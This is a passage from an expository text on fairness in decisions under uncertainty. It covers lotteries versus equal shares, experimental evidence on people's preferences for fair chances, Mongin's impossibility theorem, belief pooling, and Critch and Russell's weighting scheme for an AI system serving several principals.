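All three lotteries are envy-free ex ante, so averaging first doesn't distinguish them. Only the last also meets the ex post standard. When people value the items identically, they can always satisfy both standards by finding one division that meets the ex post standard and then drawing lots for the bundles. When tastes differ, swapping bundles can give both people things they don't want, and a suitable lottery is harder to find.

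Aziz and colleagues extend the idea to electing committees. Suppose four voters are choosing two members. Three voters approve only of A1 and A2, and the fourth approves only of B1 and B2. One fair-sounding procedure draws a voter at random and elects that voter's two favourites. Each of the three voters can then expect 1.5 members they approve of, and the fourth can expect 0.5, in proportion to the size of each group. But there is a one-in-four chance that the fourth voter is drawn and the other three get no members they approve of.

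Instead, the procedure could always elect A1 and flip a coin between A2 and B1. Everyone's expectations stay the same, and the majority always has a representative. Aziz and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees every group a fair share in expectation and elects only committees that meet an established standard of proportional representation.

The same method applies to Ada and Ben's utilities. A designer could average first but allow only policies that never leave anyone below some minimum. The system has to choose *share* if the minimum is 3, but it can flip the coin if the minimum is 1. The designer no longer needs a value for *a* but must justify the minimum, and a small change in it can reverse the decision.

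### Offering a choice of policies

A designer who can't defend a single objective can give decision-makers a short list of policies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues compute such a list, which they call a *portfolio*, for the generalised means. The designer sets a target, such as 90%. For every power p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the list must achieve at least 90% of the highest score possible at that p.

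The algorithm starts with a p low enough (about −24 for 12 stakeholders and a 90% target) that the generalised mean is close to the minimum. It finds the best policy there, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy is sure to meet the target. It finds the best policy at that new p and repeats the process until it reaches p = 1. Because generalised means never fall as p rises, a policy whose score at the lower end of an interval is at least 90% of the best score at the upper end meets the target everywhere in between.

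If the algorithm can find the best policy at each p it tries, the list's length is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/t), where t is the target and κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This limit doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders, but it grows as the target gets stricter, rising about tenfold when the target moves from 90% to 99%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, on health workers' calls to participants in an Indian maternal health programme, and on a simulated taxi serving four routes. For each list, the table shows the lowest share of the best possible score across the values of p they checked, compared with lists of the same length chosen at random.

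| Setting | Order | Policies | Portfolio | Random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | Averaging first | 4 | 99.8% | 88.8% | 60.9% |
| Health calls | Averaging first | 2 | 98.2% | 94.1% | 54.5% |
| Taxi | Combining first | 3 | 97% | 65% | 54% |
| Taxi | Combining first | 8 | 87% | 67% | 71% |

The last taxi portfolio missed its 90% target, probably because the learning algorithm didn't always find the best policy. In all three settings the researchers chose from a fixed set of already trained policies, so the percentages are relative to the best policy in that set. The search can also take a lot of computation. A portfolio of ten taxi policies required solving 144 optimisation problems and reached 99%, while another method solved only ten and reached 92%.

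The method works with either order, but each portfolio uses one order and varies only p. A designer unsure about the order can build a similar portfolio by varying a. For Ada and Ben, with the geometric mean, the coin scores 3 + 2a and *share* scores 4. No other policy beats both, so a portfolio of these two contains the best policy for every a. *Share* alone would always achieve at least 80% of the best score, and the coin alone at least 75%. Decision-makers who accept the geometric mean and choose the coin from this portfolio give chances at least half the weight.

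## What people choose when they decide for others

A designer who wants to set the weight on chances by asking people can draw on experiments in which participants divide money, or chances of getting money. In some, participants are impartial spectators, who decide for others and gain nothing from their choice. In others, their own money is at stake, so selfishness mixes with their views about fairness. The spectator experiments are the closer match for a system that serves Ada and Ben, because the system should have no stake of its own.

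### Dividing lottery tickets between two families

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, studied 702 spectators at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, a computer had already divided ten of 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, and the spectator divided the other ten. The family holding the winning ticket received a $10 donation. Spectators earned $15 whatever they chose. They saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to think one more deserving.

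Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to family A and two to family B. If a participant then gives two to A and eight to B, each family has ten tickets and a 50% chance. If the participant instead gives five to each, A has 13 tickets and a 65% chance.

Participants who divided their tickets before the draw usually equalised the families' overall chances. Another group first learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, though not which one. This made the computer's tickets worthless, and the most common choice was to give each family five. Equalising overall chances was 34 percentage points less common than in the first group, and splitting the participant's own tickets evenly was 35 points more common.

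In the main test, participants divided their tickets before the draw. If one of those tickets then won, they were unexpectedly allowed to change the division. In 44.3% of these decisions, participants equalised overall chances before the draw and switched to five each afterwards. They equalised overall chances and kept that division in only 17.2%. The switch was just as common among people who had already practised making decisions after the draw.

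Switching undoes what the first decision achieved. If family A holds all ten of the computer's tickets and the participant redivides B's ten tickets equally whenever one of them wins, A's chance rises from 50% to 75%. Ada's chance rises in the same way when the evaluator flips again only after Ben wins.

Andreoni and colleagues call the even split after the news "ex post fair", but combining first with a symmetric welfare function ranks every division of the chances equally, as in Diamond's example. The even split is a second fair lottery, which comes from applying averaging first again to the chances that remain.

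Participants cared how the tickets were divided. In one version, the researchers offered to enlarge the prize if the participant moved all ten tickets to the family they had treated less favourably. Participants refused an extra ten cents in 75% of tasks and an extra $5 in 47%. Someone who combines the families' values before averaging over outcomes should accept any increase, because one family wins either way and the prize is larger. These refusals are strong evidence that many people value fair chances for their own sake.

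### Plans and commitments

The switch has two possible explanations. People may want equal overall chances and lose sight of that aim once they hear the news. Or they may follow a simple rule of always dividing things equally between people who are alike. Andreoni and colleagues ran two tests to tell these explanations apart.

In one study, 46 participants gave instructions before the draw for what to do if one of their tickets won. Someone who wants equal overall chances should repeat the original division, which already specifies who gets the prize for every possible winning ticket. Participants equalised overall chances in 66% of their original decisions but in only 16% of their instructions, while 57% of the instructions called for five tickets each. Results were almost the same for people who decided after learning that one of their tickets had won, with 15% of decisions equalising overall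 chances and 53% giving five tickets each.

In the other test, 72 participants first went through four rounds with surprise revisions, so they could notice their habit of switching. In the next four rounds, they could give up the option to revise. They gave it up 40.6% of the time, kept it 30.2%, and said they did not care 29.2%.

People who gave up the option to revise may not have been trying to protect their original decision. The people who had switched most consistently in the early rounds gave it up only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering the same question twice. People who kept the option revised 85.4% of their decisions.

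Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to follow the simple rule. Participants' explanations fit this, since nearly everyone who switched said they were equalising the chances both times, and nobody mentioned a conflict. The experiment does not show whether people would keep the rule after seeing that it gives one family a 75% chance. Some may not have worked this out, while others may think that each new decision calls for an equal split.

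The ticket task also provides little evidence about the choice between *share* and the coin, because no division of tickets lets both families receive something. The participants were students, few of them strongly conservative, and the prize was only $10.

### Planning for ten other people

In *Managing social risks*, Rohde and Rohde (2015) did offer equal results. They asked 55 students in Rotterdam, nearly all studying economics, to choose how to distribute money among ten other participants. The chooser always received €7.50, plus €5 for taking part. At the end of each session, the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice by one randomly selected person.

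In the simplest version, recipients could get €10 or €5, and the choosers compared five methods:

- *Separate coins*: each recipient has their own coin flip for €10 or €5.
- *One coin*: a single flip gives everyone €10 or everyone €5.
- *Random winners*: a draw selects five people to get €10, and the others get €5.
- *Winners by ID*: the five people whose student numbers have the lowest digit sums get €10, and the others get €5.
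- *Equal amounts*: everyone gets €7.50.

Two other versions changed the amounts and odds but kept the average at €7.50. The table pools all three versions. Its last two columns show what each order recommends if euros count as utility and W is the geometric mean.

| Choice | Chose the first | Averaging first | Combining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winners or winners by ID | 68% | Random winners | Tie |
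| One coin or random winners | 61% | Tie | One coin |
| Equal amounts or random winners | 64% | Tie | Equal amounts |
| Separate coins or random winners | 73% | Tie | Separate coins, narrowly |
| Separate coins or one coin | 58% | Tie | One coin |
| Equal amounts or one coin | 56% | Tie | Tie |

Chance can't easily explain any of these majorities except the last. The preference for random winners over winners by ID shows concern for each person's chances, since both methods leave five people with more and five with less. The preference for one coin over random winners shows concern for results, since each recipient's odds are the same under both. A planner who uses only one order would be indifferent in one of these two comparisons, so the majority choices favour an objective that counts both chances and results.

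The preference for equal amounts over random winners is weaker evidence because the choosers may have thought that recipients dislike risk. For a risk-averse recipient, €7.50 for certain has a higher expected utility than an even chance of €10 or €5.

Most choosers (58%) preferred separate coins to one coin. No mixture of the two scores in the table explains this, because averaging first ranks the two options equally and combining first ranks one coin higher. Rohde and Rohde fitted a statistical model with four measures and found that choosers disliked unequal expectations and individual risk but liked unequal results and risk to the group's total. When they left out the other three measures, the apparent liking for unequal results became a dislike. Four coefficients can reproduce almost any ranking of five methods, so the model mostly restates the choices. Rohde and Rohde suggest that people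 may prefer options that leave more to chance because they then feel less responsible for the result.

Choosers also disagreed. Only 37 of the 55 followed the majority ranking in at least two-thirds of their choices, and on some comparisons, 10% to 25% always chose the opposite. They could not say they were indifferent, so some answers may have been arbitrary. The stakes were also small, although Rohde and Rohde report that earlier surveys about life-and-death health and safety risks found similar preferences.

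### Deciders with their own money at stake

*Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012) tested whether people still care about fair chances when fairness costs them money. The researchers paired 152 students at the University of Maryland, and one student in each pair divided 100 tokens, worth $10 in all, between the two of them. The same 76 deciders completed every task, and the researchers paid out one task chosen at random.

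| What a token given to the recipient buys | Average tokens given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cents for certain | 21.1 | 50% |
| One percentage point of a chance of $10 | 15.6 | 49% |
| Two percentage points of a chance of $5 | 15.4 | 39% |
| One percentage point of a chance of $10, taken from the decider's own chance, with one winner | 18.2 | 57% |
| The same, with a separate draw for each person | 16.3 | 54% |

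In the first three tasks the decider kept the remaining tokens as money, and in the last two as chances. The expected payments were therefore the same in all five tasks, since each token given moved ten cents, on average, from the decider to the recipient.

In the one-winner task, as in Diamond's example, one person always gets the whole prize. Deciders who combine people's values before averaging over outcomes should keep every token if they even slightly prefer winning to losing. Yet 33 of the 76 gave some away, and the average gift did not differ significantly from that in the riskless task.

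Expected payments cannot explain all the choices either. Deciders who cared only about expected payments would have given the same amount in every task, but deciders gave less when the recipient faced a risk and they did not. Brock and colleagues conclude that a combination of the two concerns may describe behaviour best. They also suggest that risk partly hides selfishness, because a recipient who gets nothing from a lottery cannot tell whether the decider was mean or the draw was unlucky. This experiment alone cannot separate that motive from a view about fairness.

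In a sixth task, deciders could change how much risk each person carried but not either person's expected payment. Deciders who had given more in the riskless task tended to make the two risks more equal. This suggests that the same concern for equality guides both kinds of choice.

*Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) measured both concerns in more detail. Its 158 participants, recruited through a university in Lima, each made 178 decisions that affected themselves and an anonymous partner. In 50 of these decisions, participants chose how much risk to take, and the partner always received the same amount as they did. Another 50 decisions had the same prices and odds, but the partner received what the participant would have received if the other of the two possible events had occurred.

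Both people had the same expected result in each of these choices, so averaging over outcomes first would treat the two sets of choices alike. Participants chose the safe option over 50% more often when their partner's luck was the reverse of their own, so unequal results made them more cautious.

In another 28 decisions, participants set the probabilities of two fixed outcomes, such as 85 for themselves and 5 for their partner, or the reverse. Between 50% and 60% of participants consistently shared the chances with their partner, although this lowered their own prospects. This proportion is higher than in earlier experiments. Feldman and López Vargas attribute the difference to offering people many more combinations of outcomes.

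Feldman and López Vargas also tested a prediction of the mixed objective that Fudenberg and Levine proposed and Saito derived from axioms. In a flexible version of that objective, people who put more weight on chances should also accept more risk, because the averaging-first part ignores how widely results vary. They found no evidence of this link. A designer should therefore not infer the weight people put on chances from how much risk they accept.

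People may also care whether an unequal result came from luck or choice. In a 2013 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, people could redistribute money after a risk had played out. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the experiment found people especially unwilling to accept unequal results that came from luck rather than choice. Brock and colleagues see mixed motives in it, since people cared about fair chances but still redistributed afterwards. If a system flips a coin between Ada and Ben, the loser has not chosen the gamble, so people may want to compensate the loser even if they approved of the flip.

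People who stand to lose also have a selfish reason to reject a draw. Andreoni and colleagues discuss an earlier two-player experiment in which chance favoured one player in the payoffs. Players changed their decisions fairly rarely after learning who had been favoured. But each player's own payment was at stake, so a change of mind could reflect self-interest, which makes this result hard to compare with the frequent switching of spectators.

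### Should these findings bind a designer?

An experiment can show what people prefer without showing that they are right. Andreoni and colleagues say they studied the criteria people use and did not try to derive criteria for judging whether a choice is ethical. Even if most people would redivide the tickets after the news, a designer still has to ask whether a system should do so and give one family a 75% chance.

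People's preferences deserve the most weight on questions that arguments don't settle. No axiom determines how much chances should count relative to results, and the people a system serves have a better claim to decide this than its engineers. Their answers deserve less weight when they depend on how the question is framed. Before the draw, most participants in San Diego equalised overall chances when asked for a division but split their own tickets evenly when asked for an instruction, although both answers determined who would win with each ticket. A designer can't follow both answers, and should show people the consequences before asking again.

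The findings are useful even to a designer who rejects the participants' preferences. Andreoni and colleagues predict that a society of people like their participants would adopt policies that promote equal opportunity, then undermine them by consensus once winners and losers emerge. In their example, people may accept a rule that lets everyone buy fairly priced health insurance while healthy, but later demand affordable cover for those who fell ill without buying it. Operators of a system that allocates by lottery should expect similar demands for a second draw. They need to decide in advance whether to allow one, and to tell people before the first draw.

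None of these samples represents a particular group of patients, tenants or benefit claimants. Most participants were students dividing small sums among strangers with equal claims. A designer who wants to rely on people's preferences has to ask the people concerned, or a panel that represents them.

### Four questions for a panel

The following questions ask panel members to decide for Ada and Ben, who have equal claims. Members should not know which of the two they might resemble, and should be able to answer "no preference".

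| Question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equality without chance | Ada gets 9 and Ben gets 1 | Each gets 4 |
| 2. The value of a fair chance | Ada gets 9 and Ben gets 1 | A fair coin decides who gets 8.9 and who gets 0.9 |
| 3. Chances against results | A fair coin decides who gets 9 and who gets 1 | Each gets 4 |
| 4. After the draw | If the coin in question 3 favours Ada, carry out the result | If it favours Ada, flip again or give each 4 |

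These numbers are utilities, so the designer has to replace them with real outcomes. If the best outcome has utility 9 and the worst has utility 1, an outcome with utility 4 is one that recipients like as much as a 3/8 chance of the best and a 5/8 chance of the worst. If the numbers were hours or money instead, the panel's choices would reflect both its view of fairness and its guesses about how recipients feel about risk.

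Choosing the coin in question 2 lowers each person's outcome by 0.1. Without this reduction, someone who combines people's values before averaging over outcomes would be indifferent between the two options and might choose the coin anyway. With the reduction, both possible results of the coin are worse than the first option, so choosing it shows that the panel member values the chance itself.

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | What the answers indicate |
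|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | Ada gets 9 | 4 each | Combining first |
| 4 each | Coin | Coin | Averaging first, or a mixture that gives chances a high weight |
| 4 each | Coin | 4 each | A mixture that gives chances a lower weight, or combining first with a penalty for unfair treatment |
| Ada gets 9 | Either | Coin | Weak concern for equality, so both orders choose the coin over *share* |

With the geometric mean, choosing the coin in question 2 implies that the weight on chances is above about 0.08, and choosing it in question 3 implies that the weight is above 0.5. The third pattern therefore implies a weight between those values. If someone chooses 4 each in question 1, refuses the coin in question 2 and chooses it in question 3, neither order nor any mixture of the two fits their answers, and the designer should check that they understood the questions.

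Question 4 matters most for people who chose the coin in question 3. If they would carry out its result, the system can adopt their plan and keep to it. If they would flip again only when Ada wins, the designer should point out that her chance falls to one in four. If they would give each person 4 whichever way the coin lands, the plan has the same result as choosing *share* at the start. They should then answer questions 3 and 4 again, and the designer should use the second answers. Some may still want a new draw each time, as many of Andreoni and colleagues' participants did. These people are unlikely to accept the result of a single lottery.

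The designer should vary the order of the first three questions and swap Ada's and Ben's roles for half the panel. The designer should also record each person's full pattern of answers, because the majority answers to separate questions can form a pattern that hardly anyone holds. The panel should be larger than Rohde and Rohde's group of 55 choosers, for which a 60% to 40% split on a single question was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A panel of about 200 would have an 80% probability of detecting a true split of that size.

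## Whose probabilities to use when stakeholders disagree

Averaging over outcomes requires a probability for each one. Ada and Ben can agree on the odds of a fair coin, but they may disagree about how an epidemic will spread or whether a new clinic will attract patients. An evaluator who averages first can let each person use their own probabilities, because each expected utility concerns only one person. An evaluator who combines utilities first has one welfare score for each outcome, and needs one set of probabilities to average the scores.

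As a result, the order can matter even for a plain sum. Suppose Ada assigns a probability of 0.6 to state 1 and 0.4 to state 2, while Ben does the reverse. An option gives Ada 20 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and Ben −10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. Without the option, each gets 0. Both expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from it. The table also shows the results for a loss of 25 instead of 10.

| Option | Each person expects | Total in either state | Sum, averaging first | Sum, combining first |
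|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss (20 or −10) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Large loss (20 or −25) | 2 | −5 | **4** | −5 |

Averaging first accepts the large-loss option, and combining first rejects it whatever probabilities the evaluator uses.

### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when beliefs differ. Mongin and Pivato state the result for two people, using these assumptions:

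- Ada, Ben and the evaluator each maximise expected utility, using their own probabilities.
- The evaluator respects Ada and Ben's unanimous preferences.
- Ada and Ben rank at least one pair of options the same way.

Under these conditions, if Ada and Ben have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities. An evaluator therefore can't meet the conditions for people who differ in both what they want and what they believe.

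As in Harsanyi's proof, the evaluator's score must be a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. With equal weights, state 1 contributes 0.6 times Ada's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's, and state 2 contributes 0.4 times Ada's plus 0.6 times Ben's. Ada's utility therefore gets 1.5 times the weight of Ben's in state 1 but only two-thirds the weight of Ben's in state 2. An evaluator who maximises expected utility must value outcomes by the same utility function in both states, so these two ratios would have to be equal. Changing the original weights multiplies both ratios by the same factor, so they never match.

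The ratios would match if Ada and Ben had the same probabilities. If they had the same utility function instead, the mismatch would not matter, and the evaluator could average their probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator has to give one of them no weight, which makes the other a dictator. The problem remains even if the evaluator only has to satisfy statewise dominance, rather than expected utility.

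### Spurious unanimity

Mongin traced the impossibility to *spurious unanimity*, in which people make the same choice only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want. Ada supports the small-loss option because she expects state 1, and Ben supports it because he expects state 2. Fleurbaey argues that unanimity matters little if full information would end it. That argument is stronger here than for a coin flip, where Ada and Ben at least agree on the odds.

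Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe a government considering a bridge between an island and the mainland. The islanders want and expect traffic to flow mostly towards the mainland, while the mainlanders want and expect the opposite. Both groups support the bridge, but at least one is wrong about the traffic. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar example about voting rules. Supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

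A choice that people support for conflicting reasons may still be a good one. The small-loss option produces a total of 10 in either state, and if Ada and Ben both gave state 1 a probability of 0.5, each would expect 5. No single probability would lead both to expect a gain from the large-loss option. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler based a test called *No-Betting Pareto* on this difference. Under this test, unanimous support for an option counts only if some shared probability distribution would lead everyone to expect to do at least as well with the option as without it. Of the two options, only the small-loss one meets this condition.

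### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a stricter limit, under which the evaluator has to respect a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities of all the events that determine the results. Under this condition, the evaluator must use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities (*linear pooling*). With equal weights, the pooled probability of state 1 is 0.5, and the evaluator rejects the large-loss option even though Ada and Ben both want it.

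Mongin and Pivato show that this principle can fail when people have private information. Someone draws a card from a deck with one joker. Ada and Ben can bet together on either an ordinary card or the joker, and they will split any winnings. They both start with probabilities of 0.49 for a red card, 0.49 for a black card and 0.02 for the joker. Ada then learns that the card isn't black, and Ben learns that it isn't red.

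| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, after her news | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben, after his news | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Linear pool | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both now give an ordinary card a probability of 0.96, so under the restricted principle, the evaluator should respect their preference for betting on one. But their combined information proves that the card is the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks what the other knows.

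One proposal divides uncertainty into an objective part, on which everyone has the same probabilities, and a subjective part, on which people differ. Ada and Ben might agree about a coin but not about the weather. The evaluator respects unanimous preferences about the coin once the weather is fixed, but doesn't have to respect those that depend on conflicting weather forecasts. The evaluator still adds up weighted utilities and uses the agreed probabilities for the coin, but the evaluator's probabilities for the weather need not be related to Ada's or Ben's. This avoids both spurious unanimity and the wrong answer about the joker, but the evaluator has to get a weather forecast from somewhere else.

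### Pooling beliefs and learning from evidence

A pooled belief also has to change sensibly as evidence arrives. The standard method is *Bayes' rule*, which removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the others in proportion. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a fictional duel to show how linear pooling can conflict with Bayes' rule.

The first man would win in state 1, and the second would win in states 2 and 3. The first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5, the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and both value not fighting at 0. The group's utility is the average of the two men's utilities, so it is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Both men then learn that state 3 is impossible.

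| Beliefs | States 1, 2 and 3, before the news | States 1 and 2, after the news | Value of the duel after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear: update each man, then pool | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Linear: pool, then update | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Geometric, in either order | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

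With linear pooling, the group rejects the duel if it pools the men's beliefs after updating them, but accepts it if it pools their beliefs before updating. *Geometric pooling* avoids this conflict. It multiplies people's probabilities for each state, takes the nth root for n people, and rescales the results to total 1. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, a group must add up values linearly and pool beliefs geometrically if it updates by Bayes' rule, respects unanimity when people share all their beliefs, and doesn't change its preferences abruptly when theirs change slightly.

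Geometric pooling also gives the right answer about the card. Ada rules out black and Ben rules out red, so only the joker keeps a positive probability. But anyone who wrongly gives a state zero probability makes its pooled probability zero too. The result can also depend on how finely the designer divides the states. In the duel, the first man's chance of winning is 50.4% with three states and exactly 50% if states 2 and 3 are merged. Linear pooling gives 50% in both cases.

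Dietrich's theorem covers rules that use only people's current preferences. A system that keeps records can pool linearly once and then update the pooled forecast. In the duel, this is the same as pooling the men's updated beliefs with weights of ¾ and ¼, because the first man had given a 90% probability to what they later learned and the second only 30%.

Neither kind of pool can add up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with a 50% probability for state 1, and each sees independent evidence that is four times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Each moves to 80%, and either pool also gives 80%, although the two pieces of evidence together support 94%. A designer should therefore ask people for their evidence as well as their probabilities.

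### When people have a range of beliefs

Many people can't give a single probability and would rather give a range, such as a 40% to 60% chance of state 1. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that allowing such ranges can ease Mongin's problem. In their model, a person prefers an option only if it does better under every probability distribution they consider plausible. An evaluator can then respect unanimity and give everyone weight, as long as there is at least one distribution that all the stakeholders consider plausible.

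In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) finds that this depends on treating all plausible distributions alike. If people consider some distributions more plausible than others, and their tastes are varied enough, the evaluator must ignore someone unless everyone shares a *most* plausible distribution. For example, if Ada's single best guess is 50% and Ben's is 51%, the evaluator can't give weight to both, however much their ranges overlap.

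*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even when people have identical probability ranges. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think state A has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives each 0. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. If the evaluator must also withhold that judgment, it contradicts the plain sum, which is −40 for the reform in either state and 0 for the status quo.

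Kurata and Nakamura prove that an evaluator who always respects this kind of shared doubt must generally let one person's tastes decide everything. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* finds that the same principle leads to weighted sums instead when people are unsure of their tastes but agree on probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the principle to cases where people want the same things. For any choice of one belief from each person's range, the evaluator's range must then include some weighted average of those beliefs. If Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, the evaluator can't adopt 0.8 alone and ignore Bob's doubts.

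### One AI system, several principals

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an AI system that serves several people or organisations, called its *principals*. They look for policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges policies by their own beliefs.

In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between two people. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that gives their utilities fixed, equal weights would always share, because sharing produces a total of 40 and the bet produces 30. Like the large-loss option, the bet has a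 lower total in every state and appeals to both people only because their beliefs conflict.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own beliefs. Each principal's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the system has since observed. The result also applies to averaging first with a concave W that rises with everyone's expected utility, because the best policy under such a W is Pareto-optimal too. W therefore affects only the starting weights.

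Suppose Ada and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each and the system observes state 1:

- Ada: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- Ben: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives new weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the system then chooses between giving Ada 10 and giving Ben 12, the original weights favour Ben by 6 to 5, but the new weights favour Ada by 6 to 4.8. If Ada is right about ten such events in a row, and she and Ben both treat the events as independent, her weight rises to about 98%.

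These shifting weights let the system value the same outcome differently depending on which state occurred. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't do this, so Mongin's theorem doesn't apply to the system.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. When every move succeeded, the system headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes. On a slippery lake, its first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once.

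### Is it fair to reward good predictions?

The main argument for shifting weights is that both principals consent to it, because each prefers the arrangement in advance. It may also persuade companies or countries to share a system they would otherwise build separately. Mongin and Pivato, who derive the same weights in their own framework, add that good predictors may deserve a reward for preparing better. But they note that poor predictors may need compensation because they prepared badly, and that questions of social ethics arguably shouldn't depend on whose beliefs turned out to be correct.

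The argument from consent is weak for public services. If Ada and Ben are patients and Ben wrongly predicts a mild flu season, that is a reason to trust his next forecast less, but not to give his health less weight. People with better access to information would also gain influence over decisions that have nothing to do with forecasting. Even principals who agreed to the deal may regret it. Desai and colleagues found that the losing principal's expected reward dropped sharply once the system changed course, and they warned that losing parties may want to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben would change his mind after hearing Ada's reasons, the system should let them talk before it settles any bets.

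A designer can give more accurate forecasters more weight in predictions without giving their utilities more weight. After state 1, for example, the system can give Ada's forecasts a weight of 0.6 and Ben's 0.4 when it predicts the next event, while still weighting their utilities equally. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that a designer should choose collective beliefs and a welfare function separately, because the first is a problem about knowledge and the second is a problem of ethics.

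### Choosing a source of probabilities

The designer can use each person's beliefs, a pooled belief or the system's forecast. To see how this choice interacts with the order of aggregating and averaging, suppose Ada and Ben start with 15 each and W is the sum of logarithms. The small-loss option then gives them (35, 5) in state 1 and (5, 35) in state 2.

| Source of probabilities | Probability of state 1 | Expected utilities (Ada, Ben) | Averaging first | Combining first |
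|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's beliefs | 0.6 for Ada, 0.4 for Ben | (23, 23) | **6.27** | Needs one probability |
| Pooled belief | 0.5 | (20, 20) | **5.99** | 5.16 |
| System's forecast | 0.95 | (33.5, 6.5) | 5.38 | 5.16 |
| No option | Any | (15, 15) | 5.42 | **5.42** |

If we average over the uncertain states first, the option is acceptable under people's own beliefs or the pooled belief, but not when the system is 95% sure of state 1, because Ben's expected value is then only 6.5. If we combine people's values within each state first, the option is unacceptable at every probability, because both states have the same level of inequality.

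Using each person's beliefs suits a joint venture between informed parties who accept that the system will settle bets between them. It also avoids having to separate people's beliefs from their utilities. Ada's choices may not reveal her beliefs, because her utility may depend on the state itself. Her expected utility of 8 from the small-loss option could come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with utilities of 20 and −10, or from even odds with utilities of 24 and −8. Pivato and Tchouante note that Sprumont, partly for this reason, aggregates people's overall preferences without separating beliefs from utilities. The drawback is that the evaluator no longer maximises expected utility.

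For a public service, a single forecast with fixed weights on people's utilities is easier to defend. It can use evidence from everyone, and an assessor can check it against what happens. With such a forecast, averaging over outcomes before aggregating values guarantees only that the system chooses what everyone would prefer if they accepted the forecast, so the system may still overrule what they want given their own beliefs. If the system's forecasts have no track record, a pool of informed opinions is a reasonable substitute, provided the designer first asks people to share their evidence.

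The designer should also repeat the comparison across the range of probabilities that informed people hold. In the table, averaging first accepts the option at every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so Ada and Ben's disagreement does not affect the choice. Averaging first would reject the option only if the probability of either state rose above about 0.94, and a forecast that confident needs strong evidence.

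## What counts as one outcome

Combining first is undefined until someone decides how much one outcome covers, which could be a single decision, a month of service or a person's whole life. Suppose the system serves Ada and Ben every day, and each person's utilities add up across days. Every day it either chooses *share* or flips a fair coin between *favour Ada* and *favour Ben*. The table shows the sum of the logarithms of their total utilities over periods of different lengths, averaged over the coin flips.

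| Days in one outcome | Coin flip every day | *Share* every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | **2.77** |
| 2 | 4.09 | **4.16** |
| 3 | **5.11** | 4.97 |
| 30 | **10.00** | 9.57 |

A designer who combines first should share if one outcome covers one or two days, and flip the coin if it covers three or more. Over a long period the luck evens out, so combining first gives nearly the same result as averaging first.

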